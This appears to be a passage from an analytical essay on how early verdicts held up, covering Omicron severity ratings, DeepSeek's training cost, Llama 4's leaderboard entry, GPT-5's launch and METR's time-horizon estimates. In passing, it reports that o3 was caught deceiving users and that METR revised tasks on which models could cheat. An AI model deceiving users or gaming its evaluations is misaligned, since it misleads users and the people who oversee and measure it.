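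The January 5 update also estimated that infants under one were 8.3 times as likely to attend hospital with Omicron as with Delta. The analysis had put all children under ten in one age band. Infants go to hospital much more often than older children, and they made up 4.7% of the Omicron cases in that band but 1.9% of the Delta cases. When the team split the band in two, the estimate for infants fell to 3.5, and an apparent increase among children aged one to four almost disappeared.

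Nyberg and colleagues later found no significant difference in admissions for children under ten (1.10, interval 0.85 to 1.42). The original figure therefore mostly resulted from a design error, which the team had largely exposed in the same document. A week later, UKHSA handled the uncertainty well by rating children separately, with low confidence, and raising its confidence about adults to high.

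### Why growth showed before severity

Scientists could measure growth as soon as laboratories reported positive tests. Every case added data, and comparing two variants in the same place at the same time controlled for many other factors. Severity took longer to measure because it depends on hospital admissions and deaths, which are much rarer than cases and happen later. In the January 5 data, the average time from test to hospital admission was about five or six days for most groups of adults, and deaths take longer still.

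Rapid growth worsened the effect of this delay. Imperial's count of Omicron cases rose from 164 on December 1 to 15,804 on December 14, and half of the cases in those two weeks came from the last two days. A large total could therefore include very few people whose illness had run its course. Growth can also bias the comparison if people who become seriously ill get tested sooner after infection. A fast-growing variant will then look more dangerous than it is, because more of its cases are recent.

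UKHSA's ratings held up well because of this difference. The agency gave firm answers on growth first, then on immune escape, and waited almost three weeks before rating severity. Later evidence did not reverse any of its main ratings for adults. But the ratings also held up partly because their wording was cautious. "At least as transmissible as Delta" was unlikely to turn out wrong, and a decision maker could do little with "insufficient data".

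The British government acted before the severity data arrived. On December 8 it announced guidance to work from home and wider mask rules in England, and four days later it promised to offer every adult a booster by the end of the month. It based these measures on findings about Omicron's growth and immune escape, both of which held up. Nyberg and colleagues later found that a booster gave more than 70% protection against hospitalisation or death in people who caught Omicron. Omicron was already dominant in England by December 22, when UKHSA first rated its severity, so waiting for that rating would have used up most of the time in which boosters could help.

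An early and correct severity estimate might have justified lighter restrictions, but it would not have been enough on its own, because hospital admissions depend on the number of cases as well as the risk per case. At 0.41 times the risk, three times as many cases would still produce 23% more admissions. UKHSA gave a similar warning when it rated severity green. On December 21, when the published severity rating was still "insufficient data", the government had ruled out further restrictions before Christmas. Ministers may have seen early results by then, but on the public evidence that decision was a bigger gamble than the measures of December 8, because it depended much more on severity, which scientists knew least about.

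## First-week verdicts on DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 and GPT-5

Three AI models released in 2025 gained public reputations within about a week, and each was partly wrong. Many people believed the Chinese company DeepSeek had developed its R1 model for less than $6 million. Meta's Llama 4 took second place on a popular leaderboard, but with a version Meta had not released. OpenAI's GPT-5 had faults on its first day, and many users decided it was weak.

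British health officials dated their ratings of new variants and stated their confidence. Nobody recorded public opinion about the three models this way, so anyone who wants to score the first verdicts has to piece them together from share prices, news stories and blog posts.

### Where the $5.6 million figure came from

DeepSeek published the figure almost a month before R1 came out on January 20, 2025. It appeared in December with V3, the general-purpose model that DeepSeek later trained further to make R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the cost from GPU hours, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. One GPU hour is an hour's use of one graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI training. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export rules.

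DeepSeek did not publish the equivalent figures for R1 until September 2025, in a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper describing the model. The table combines the two accounts. R1-Zero was an experimental forerunner of R1.

| Training step | GPU hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
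| V3: final adjustments | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Preparing training data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The first three rows add up to the well-known $5.576 million. In the same passage, DeepSeek's researchers warned that this sum left out earlier research and test runs. It also left out salaries, because it was calculated by multiplying GPU hours by a rental price.

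Many readers took the figure for the cost of developing R1. On January 27, McKenna (2025) wrote in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* that the company said it had made R1 in two months for under $6 million, or 3% to 5% of what OpenAI had reportedly spent on its rival model o1. DeepSeek had not yet given a cost for R1. By coincidence, the number was about right for the final training of V3 and R1 together, as the table shows, but it was far below the total DeepSeek had spent to reach that point.

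It is uncertain how much too low the figure was. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, from early January, guessed that the experiments behind V3 had used two to four times as much computing as the reported run, and that a year of DeepSeek's operations cost closer to $500 million. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware alone since its founding. Both outside estimates depend on guesses about how many chips DeepSeek had.

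### The sell-off and the argument about export controls

On Monday, January 27, Nvidia's shares fell almost 17%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, a record for one day. Insurance Journal reports that the Nasdaq 100 fell 3%. Even power companies lost value, because investors had expected them to supply AI data centres. Investors reasoned that if a leading model needed so few chips, the big American companies would stop buying so many.

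The misreading of the training cost cannot explain the whole fall, because the V3 figure had been public for a month without causing a panic. On the day of the sell-off, Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, listed other reasons for the alarm, including the shock that a Chinese company had nearly caught up and the low price of using its models. These reasons were sound, and an investor who understood the training cost could still have sold Nvidia shares because of them. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

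Opponents of US export controls, which bar Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, drew a conclusion about policy just as fast. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, reports that critics took DeepSeek's success as evidence that the controls were not working, and that some thought they had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient. The law professor Angela Zhang had made this argument in the *Financial Times* the week before. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) repeated it on January 29, suggesting that the controls might be speeding up China's progress.

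Some technical evidence supports the claim about efficiency. H800 chips exchange data more slowly than the H100 chips sold elsewhere. Stratechery points out that DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip to manage this traffic, a laborious step that made sense only because they were using H800s.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought the export controls had not failed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion, and guessed that the major American companies had only two to three times as many. DeepSeek had probably bought many of these chips legally, since the United States did not ban sales of the H800 to China until October 2023. Amodei thought the controls were meant to keep China from getting the millions of chips that he expected the most powerful models to need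 by 2026 or 2027, not to stop a Chinese company from getting tens of thousands.

If that was the purpose, R1 was hardly a test of it, because a model trained largely on chips that were legal when sold is little evidence of what a ban on those chips will do. Amodei, who made this point about timing, had an interest in the matter as a competitor of DeepSeek who had publicly called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier, but the point doesn't depend on his motives.

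### Corrections to the cost figure

Anyone who opened the V3 report could have found the correction before the error did any damage. Interconnects quoted DeepSeek's warning about excluded costs in its January analysis, and by January 27 the same warning was easy to find in the news. Stratechery printed the whole passage that day. McKenna's article repeated the misreading near the top but later quoted the investor Gavin Baker, who called the $6 million price tag for R1 wildly misleading and cited the exclusion.

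Amodei compared the training costs of individual models, which most of the coverage had not done. People had set DeepSeek's $6 million against the billions that American companies spent, but the first figure covered one training run and the second covered entire research budgets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a competing Anthropic model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold each year. At that rate, a model as good as Sonnet should have been three to four times cheaper to train by then, and V3, which he rated somewhat below Sonnet, about eight times cheaper. V3 was therefore roughly where the trend predicted, or a little behind it. Amodei did not give Sonnet's exact cost, so outsiders cannot check the calculation.

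Some sceptics overcorrected and decided that DeepSeek had lied. Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, said on television that the company had about 50,000 H100s that it could not talk about. Stratechery suspected that Wang had misunderstood an earlier report of 50,000 "Hopper" chips, a family that includes both the H100 and the H800. Amodei had made the same mistake in interviews and corrected it in a footnote to his essay.

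A short calculation shows that the published figure was plausible. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use (parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model). V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

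Epoch AI assumed that one H800 can perform up to 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that speed, 2,048 chips could have performed about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in the 55 days of the main run, more than four times what V3 needed. The run therefore used about 23% of the chips' maximum capacity. Real training never reaches a chip's top speed, but Epoch AI thought that 23% was unimpressive, so the harder question was why the run had cost so much. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) later used a different formula and reached a similar result, predicting about 2.5 million GPU hours, compared with the 2.8 million that DeepSeek had reported.

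The error was therefore in readers' interpretation of DeepSeek's number. The number was sound and came with a clear statement of what it excluded, but readers used it to judge the cost of developing advanced AI, which made that cost look lower than it was. The correction time was close to zero because people published corrections before and during the sell-off, but a correction in a newsletter did not stop investors from selling.

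Many investors seem to have learned this soon afterwards. Nvidia's shares recovered part of the loss the next day, and Insurance Journal reports that investors worried less over the following weeks as they learned more about DeepSeek. A year later the shares were 58% above their level after the sell-off, so anyone who sold on January 27 and stayed out missed that gain. Analysts expected Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to invest about $475 billion in 2026, so the feared spending cuts had not happened. These spending figures are better evidence than the share price that the first reading was wrong, because a share price reflects many things besides one model's training cost.

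When DeepSeek published R1's own training cost of $294,000 in September, much of the coverage repeated January's mistake. That sum was only 5% of the total training cost in the table because it left out V3, the base model. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* contrasted it with the much higher figures reported for American rivals. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* treated it as a refutation of Amodei's forecast that a new model might one day cost $100 billion. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* did mention the base model's cost of roughly $6 million, but under a subheading that gave the price as $300,000.

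### Llama 4's place on the leaderboard

Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, 2025. In its announcement, Meta reported that the Maverick version scored 1417 on LMArena, ahead of GPT-4o and slightly behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. LMArena, previously called Chatbot Arena, is a leaderboard based on visitors' votes between unnamed models.

The site converts these votes into scores much like chess ratings, which account for each opponent's strength. On the usual chess scale, a model that leads another by *d* points is expected to win 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. A ranking can therefore look decisive even when the lower-ranked model gets more than a third of the votes.

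The 1417 points went to a model listed on the site as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had adjusted to appeal to human voters and which differed from the one people could download. Meta did not hide that it was an experimental chat version, but Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that many people assumed it behaved like the public release. Users soon noticed that the public Maverick did not write the lively, emoji-filled answers that had been winning votes.

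By April 8, LMArena had responded in a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a customised model, and that Meta had not read the site's policy as LMArena intended. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the contests to show what voters had preferred, and promised to test the public version.

The public version did much worse. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who found it in 32nd place on April 11. It ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for months.

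LMArena already had a tool called style control, which adjusts scores for features such as length and formatting to detect answers that win because of their presentation. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that Maverick fell from second to fifth place with style control switched on. A reader who made this check would reasonably have concluded that Maverick was still among the best models. But the adjusted score was still for the experimental version, so it could not show how a different model would perform.

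This was a design error. As far as anyone has shown, LMArena counted the votes correctly, but people had voted on a different version of Maverick from the public one, so the result overstated how well the public version would do. LMArena acknowledged the problem within three days of the release and ranked the public version within six.

It is less clear whether the people who had acted on the first ranking heard the news. A company that had picked Maverick because it ranked second would have had to check the leaderboard again, and the user quoted by Tech Edition said readers had probably missed the new entry because they would have to scroll so far down to see it. But Maverick was free to download, so anyone who had started using it could judge its answers directly, whereas an investor in January 2025 had no direct way to check DeepSeek's research budget.

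### What LMArena changed, and what critics wanted

LMArena said it would update its policies to support fair and reproducible evaluations. Tech Edition reports that LMArena also decided to score only the unmodified Maverick from then on. LMArena last revised its published leaderboard policy on May 27, 2025.

Critics thought the problem went well beyond one entry. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million contests and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that LMArena let a few large companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. The version on the public leaderboard was not necessarily the one customers could use.

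Choosing the highest of many scores inflates the result even if each score is measured fairly. Suppose a company enters 27 equally good versions of a model, and each score has a standard error of 10 points (an invented figure). The highest score will on average be about two standard errors, or 20 points, above the true value. In practice some versions are better than others, so part of the gain from choosing is real, but a reader who sees only the winning score cannot tell how much.

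Access to the site's data may matter more. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the contest data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received less than a third. They also trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from the site. The model won 49.9% of its comparisons when 70% of its training data came from the leaderboard, and 23.5% when none did. A company with more of this data can therefore raise its rank without improving its model much for other purposes.

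They recommended that LMArena publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and limit each company to about three private versions at a time. They also wanted it to show models to voters more evenly, remove open and proprietary models at the same rate, and announce each removal. They had counted 205 models removed without notice, while the official list of removed models had 47.

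Several of these researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised and had entered its own models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that voters saw one of Cohere's models less often than rival ones. Their strongest evidence on Llama 4 is the number of private versions, which does not depend on anyone's opinion of the leaderboard, but it does not prove that the entry with 1417 points was simply the luckiest of the 27.

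### GPT-5's first day and the talk of a stall

The verdict on GPT-5 was wrong in the other direction. OpenAI launched the model on August 7, 2025, after more than two years of speculation about a successor to GPT-4. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 combined faster and slower models, and a router chose between them for each question. The router broke down for part of the first day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that the fault had made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was.

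Goedecke remembers the mood at the launch as very negative, with a consensus that the model was not strong. Some people, most prominently the AI critic Gary Marcus, took it as a sign that AI progress was stalling. But Goedecke notes that Marcus had also written that GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek showed that progress had hit a wall. Readers learn little about a particular model from a critic who reaches the same verdict after nearly every release, even though he may one day be right.

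Three months later, Goedecke considered GPT-5 very strong at agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out a task over many steps. He preferred GPT-5-Codex, a version for programmers, to Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5-Codex was slower, but in his experience it solved more of the hard problems. He thought the two GPT-5 models had ended Anthropic's monopoly on agentic programming.

Measurements did not support the idea of a stall either. When GPT-5 launched, METR estimated its time horizon at a little over two hours, the longest of any model it had tested. Ten months later, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was several times as long, though less certain.

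The first-week verdicts on GPT-5 mixed two errors. People who tried the model while the router was down were testing a broken product, which amounts to a design error, and OpenAI explained the fault within a day. The claim that progress had stalled was overreach, because even an accurate impression of one chatbot in one week could not show where the field was going. There was no clear point at which that claim was corrected. Goedecke, who follows new models closely, took about three months to change his mind about GPT-5, so Altman's explanation was evidently not enough to repair the model's reputation.

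The first critics may have been less wrong than this suggests. Some of the praise in November was for GPT-5-Codex, a later version that OpenAI had trained further for programming and that nobody could have tried in the first week of August. Critics who found GPT-5 disappointing in conversation could also have been right about that, but missed how well it handled long programming tasks.

### Whether it takes months to judge a model

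Goedecke concludes from this experience that nobody knows how good a model is when it comes out, not even the company that made it. One reason is that benchmarks cover only a small part of real work, which is hard to turn into tests because real problems come with so much context. SWE-Bench, a well-known set of programming tasks, uses only Python. Companies also have a strong financial motive to do well on benchmarks. Goedecke is fairly confident that no big company will release a model before finding some tests on which it beats its competitors. If so, good scores at launch carry little information, because every new model has them.

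He also thinks that informal trials have become less useful as models have improved. Models now answer simple trick questions correctly. Many people ask each new model to draw the same odd picture, such as a pelican riding a bicycle, but once all the drawings are decent, it is hard to say what a better drawing proves.

Goedecke argues that a person may be unable to see progress beyond their own ability. He is a modest chess player who would lose to a program from the early 1980s and to every better one since. Judging only by his own games, he would think chess programs had stopped improving decades ago. Similarly, a model that keeps getting smarter might seem to improve quickly until it matches the person judging it, and then seem to stop improving.

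The chess example also shows how people can track the progress of programs that play better than they do. The programs play each other, and the recorded results show that they kept improving. Many of the tasks that people give to AI models can be checked in a similar way. For example, code either passes its tests or fails them. Goedecke's argument is strongest for work without such a check, such as deciding whether the design of a large piece of software will cause trouble in a year.

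Some first impressions have been right, and R1 is a good example. On January 24, 2025, four days after its release, R1 shared first place on LMArena with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model, with style control switched on. Wang, who doubted DeepSeek's account of its chips, said that Scale AI's tests had confirmed that R1 could compete with the best American models. Epoch AI compared the published scores on 11 benchmarks and found that o1 scored higher on six and R1 on five. It expected o1 to be slightly better overall, because companies tend to publish the tests on which their own models do well.

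That judgement still held in September, when the AI researcher Huan Sun told Scientific American that R1 remained very competitive for research. It offered one of the best balances of ability and cost on a set of scientific tasks that Sun's group had built, though it was not the most accurate model. So in the same week of January, the public was roughly right about what R1 could do but wrong about what it had cost to develop. Anyone could test R1 by downloading it, but checking its development cost required accounts that only DeepSeek could see.

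Quick estimates of R1's training cost were also fairly good when based on the technical details. Amodei guessed within days that turning V3 into R1 had been "probably very cheap". Epoch AI estimated about $1 million and said this was as likely to be too high as too low. The actual cost was $294,000, less than a third of that estimate, but Epoch AI had correctly concluded that this stage cost far less than training V3.

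Some first impressions of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, were specific enough for others to check. Within a week, according to Axios' *Advanced AI gets more unpredictable*, reviewers had praised its ability to search the web while working through a problem, but had also caught it making mathematical errors and deceiving users. In OpenAI's own tests, o3 made up answers more than twice as often as o1 on one benchmark. The same week, the economist Tyler Cowen declared that o3 was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. He dismissed benchmarks and said he knew AGI when he saw it, so there is no agreed way to check his claim.

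Even where Goedecke is correct, waiting to judge a model can mean that newer ones come out first. By the time he had made up his mind about GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI had released its successor, GPT-5.1-Codex, and Google had released Gemini 3 Pro. He was still deciding which of the two was worth testing.

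## METR's time-horizon estimates and their corrections

METR's time-horizon estimates are easier to score than one programmer's change of mind about GPT-5, because METR gives each model a number with an interval and keeps a dated log of additions and corrections. Many people also rely on these numbers. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits METR's chart with helping to inspire calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the calculation behind the chart, so readers can compare the size of a known error with the uncertainty METR had already stated.

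### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's suite contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian report that about four people typically try each task, but that 29% of the tasks have no valid human time, so METR uses an expert's estimate for those.

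The model then attempts each task several times, and METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure. A computer program fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve on which the predicted success rate *p* falls as the task length *t* rises:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The program chooses *h* and *β* to make the observed results as probable as possible. It gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar tasks, so that 20 versions of one problem don't count as 20 separate problems. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a success rate of 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

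Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate:

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, which is close to METR's corrected curve for Claude Opus 4.6. For a success rate of 80%, 1/p − 1 is 0.25 and 1/β is about 1.67. Since 0.25^1.67 is about 0.1, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours, a tenth of the task length at which the model has an even chance of success. For a success rate of 20%, the formula gives 121 hours. METR has no task anywhere near that long, so this figure is purely an extrapolation.

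At task lengths where a model succeeds about half the time, it tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In their data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task ended in all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Running a model on the same task again therefore adds less information than trying it on a new task.

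### How soon the estimates appear

The table compares release dates, four of them from Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6*, with the dates in METR's log.

| Model | Released | METR's estimate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 20, 2025 | Mar 6, 2025 | 45 days |
| GPT-5 | Aug 7, 2025 | Aug 6, 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 18, 2025 | Feb 3, 2026 | 77 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 24, 2025 | Dec 19, 2025 | 25 days |
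| GPT-5.2 | Dec 11, 2025 | Feb 4, 2026 | 55 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 5, 2026 | Feb 20, 2026 | 15 days |

METR must have tested GPT-5 before its launch. For the other models, the delay was at least the one to two weeks that an evaluation usually takes, and often much longer. The estimate for Gemini 3 Pro came out two days before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so it described the frontier only briefly. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models, and lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without an estimate.

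### The estimates for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

METR first put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. To calculate such an interval, METR many times draws a random set of tasks from its suite, allowing repeats, and refits the curve to each set. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, so it mainly shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite.

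On January 29, 2026, METR published new estimates based on a larger suite of tasks, which *Time Horizon 1.1* describes. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or a model could cheat. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, to 5 hours 20 minutes. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

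METR gives old and new figures for seven models, and only that GPT-4 version's new figure fell outside its old interval. This is some evidence that the old intervals were wide enough, but it is not a strong test because 155 of the 228 tasks in the new suite came from the old one.

Opus 4.6 followed within a week. Blockchain News reported that on February 20 METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. The article's headline overstated this as 14.5 hours of autonomous coding. The estimate refers to how long the tasks would take a person, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster.

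### The mistaken penalty

Eleven days later, METR corrected the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes, a cut of about 17%. METR explained that when its program scored how well each curve fitted the results, it subtracted a penalty proportional to *β*², a common technique called regularisation that discourages extreme values. Steeper curves have a larger *β* and were penalised more, so the program chose curves slightly flatter than the results justified.

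Flattening the curve raised the 50% horizons of strong models. These models succeed at most of the tasks, so the results determine the curve mainly where the success rate is well above 50%. The curve reaches 50% among the longest tasks, where METR has few results. A flatter curve falls more slowly, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

Suppose the results fix a model's success rate at 80% on 1.2-hour tasks. The curve then reaches 50% at about 12 hours with a *β* of 0.6 and at about 15 hours with a *β* of 0.55. A small change in slope can therefore produce an error about as large as the one for Opus 4.6. Weak models fail most of the tasks, so their 50% point is at the short end, and a flatter curve moves it toward even shorter tasks.

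The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. The penalty had also generally made 80% horizons too low, especially for older models.

METR says when it corrected the mistake but not when the mistake began. It had probably stood for almost a year, since METR calls the penalty the "original" setting and published its first time horizons in March 2025. The inflated figure for Opus 4.6 stood for only 11 days. This was a reporting error, because the tests were sound and the mistake was in the calculation.

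The error was much smaller than the uncertainty METR had already stated. The first estimate was about 1.2 times the corrected one, while the interval published with it ran from less than half the estimate to almost seven times it. Readers who had taken that interval into account had little reason to change their minds after the March 3 correction.

The correction made little difference to one careful forecaster. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but raised this to more than 100 hours on March 5, after seeing the corrected result for Opus 4.6. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, and pointed out that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, a count that does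 not depend on the slope of any curve.

### Larger sources of uncertainty

Later in March, METR published a review of other choices that could have changed the estimates. The table sets them beside the corrected mistake.

| Source of error or uncertainty | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken penalty | Up to 20% lower once corrected | 14.5 hours, corrected to 11 hours 59 minutes |
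| Selection of tasks | Often a factor of two either way | Interval from 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower | About 8 hours at the lowest |
| Noise in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out public tasks | Usually a change of 5% to 10% | 7 hours 11 minutes |

METR considers the selection of tasks the most important of these. The tasks vary in topic and messiness, and there are few at any given length, so a handful can change the estimate substantially. For example, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell by 40% when METR left out the 34 tasks it has published, which developers could in principle train a model on.

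Nearly all of that drop came from a few tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems in which the model has to make something run better or faster. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also did well on other problems of this type, so METR thinks the scores are probably genuine. If so, almost five hours of the 12-hour estimate depended on the model's performance on one kind of task.

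The shape of the curve matters because models sometimes fail at very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on a one-minute task, so even a few failures there make the fitted curve flatter. METR tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Better results should not lower a measure of ability, so this is a flaw in the method, though among the models METR examined it substantially affected only Opus 4.6.

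METR tried about a dozen alternatives and checked how well each predicted results on task families left out of the fitting. The best was a logistic curve with the same slope for every model. It predicted slightly better than METR's official method and gives Opus 4.6 a much lower time horizon of a little over eight hours.

METR is least sure about the effect of noise in the task lengths. It estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Averaging four successful attempts reduces the factor of three to about 1.6. But METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the noise is worst on the tasks that test the strongest models.

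This noise probably makes the longest tasks look longer than they are. If ten tasks would each take eight hours but their estimates vary, the tasks that look longest will be the ones whose estimates are too high. A model that solves them is then scored as solving longer tasks than it did. To gauge the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This cut the figure for Opus 4.6 by 36%. The method is rough, since doubling the existing noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes raised the horizon by 150%. In a simpler test, METR capped every task length at eight hours, which lowered recent estimates by only 10% to 15%.

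METR is right that reasonable choices usually leave an estimate inside its interval, but this comparison is a little too reassuring because most of these choices lower recent 50% horizons, so they don't cancel out. When METR left out the public tasks and also adjusted for noise, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours 20 minutes, almost exactly at the bottom of its interval. The published 12 hours is therefore better read as towards the high end of what METR's own alternatives support.

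### What outside re-analyses found

METR publishes its code and results, so other people can repeat the calculation with different assumptions. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) did this and reached the opposite conclusion from METR about the direction of the error. It considered human attempts that failed, which METR leaves out of its averages. If someone gives up on a task after six hours, the task may well take longer than that. Counting such attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, enough to offset much of the reduction METR had found.

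METR knew about this effect. It had left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, so correcting by the full 28% to 47% may be too much. ErnestScribbler also found that allowing for random uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%. A consistent bias would matter much more. If METR's testers were all faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

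Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned whether longer tasks are always harder for a model. METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs, so going from 3 minutes to 30 should be as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that could do the two-minute tasks was therefore close to being able to do the half-hour ones, and METR's chart exaggerated progress through that range.

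Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's on all 12 scores they used. Some of their new estimates, for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, fell outside METR's intervals. This is a more serious problem for METR than the mistaken penalty, because the intervals were supposed to account for such errors. But the affected models are mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, their curves nearly matched a version of METR's that used the same slope for every model.

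### The growth rate

METR's researchers have always cared more about the growth of time horizons than about any one model. In January, a lead author wrote in a METR post that the most important results were the long-run doubling of time horizons every six to seven months and where that trend would lead. The author had "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

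An error that multiplies every model's time horizon by the same factor, such as two, does not change the doubling time. This is why the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the exponential growth either.

The choice of tasks affected the growth rate more. With the larger suite, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because older models scored lower than before and newer ones higher. Over two years, horizons would grow about 21-fold at the old rate and 48-fold at the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them. The long-run doubling time from 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused its old estimates for the oldest models instead of retesting them.

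A bias that grows with task length could also distort the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, who would have finished faster and made those tasks look shorter than they were. In the January post, METR's author passed on a colleague's similar worry that, with so few human times for long tasks, METR might be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

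### Use beyond software

People also misread what a time horizon applies to. In follow-up research, METR found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Even within software, a 50% horizon is little help in deciding which work a company can hand over to a model, because some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. A METR author estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, more than METR has in total.

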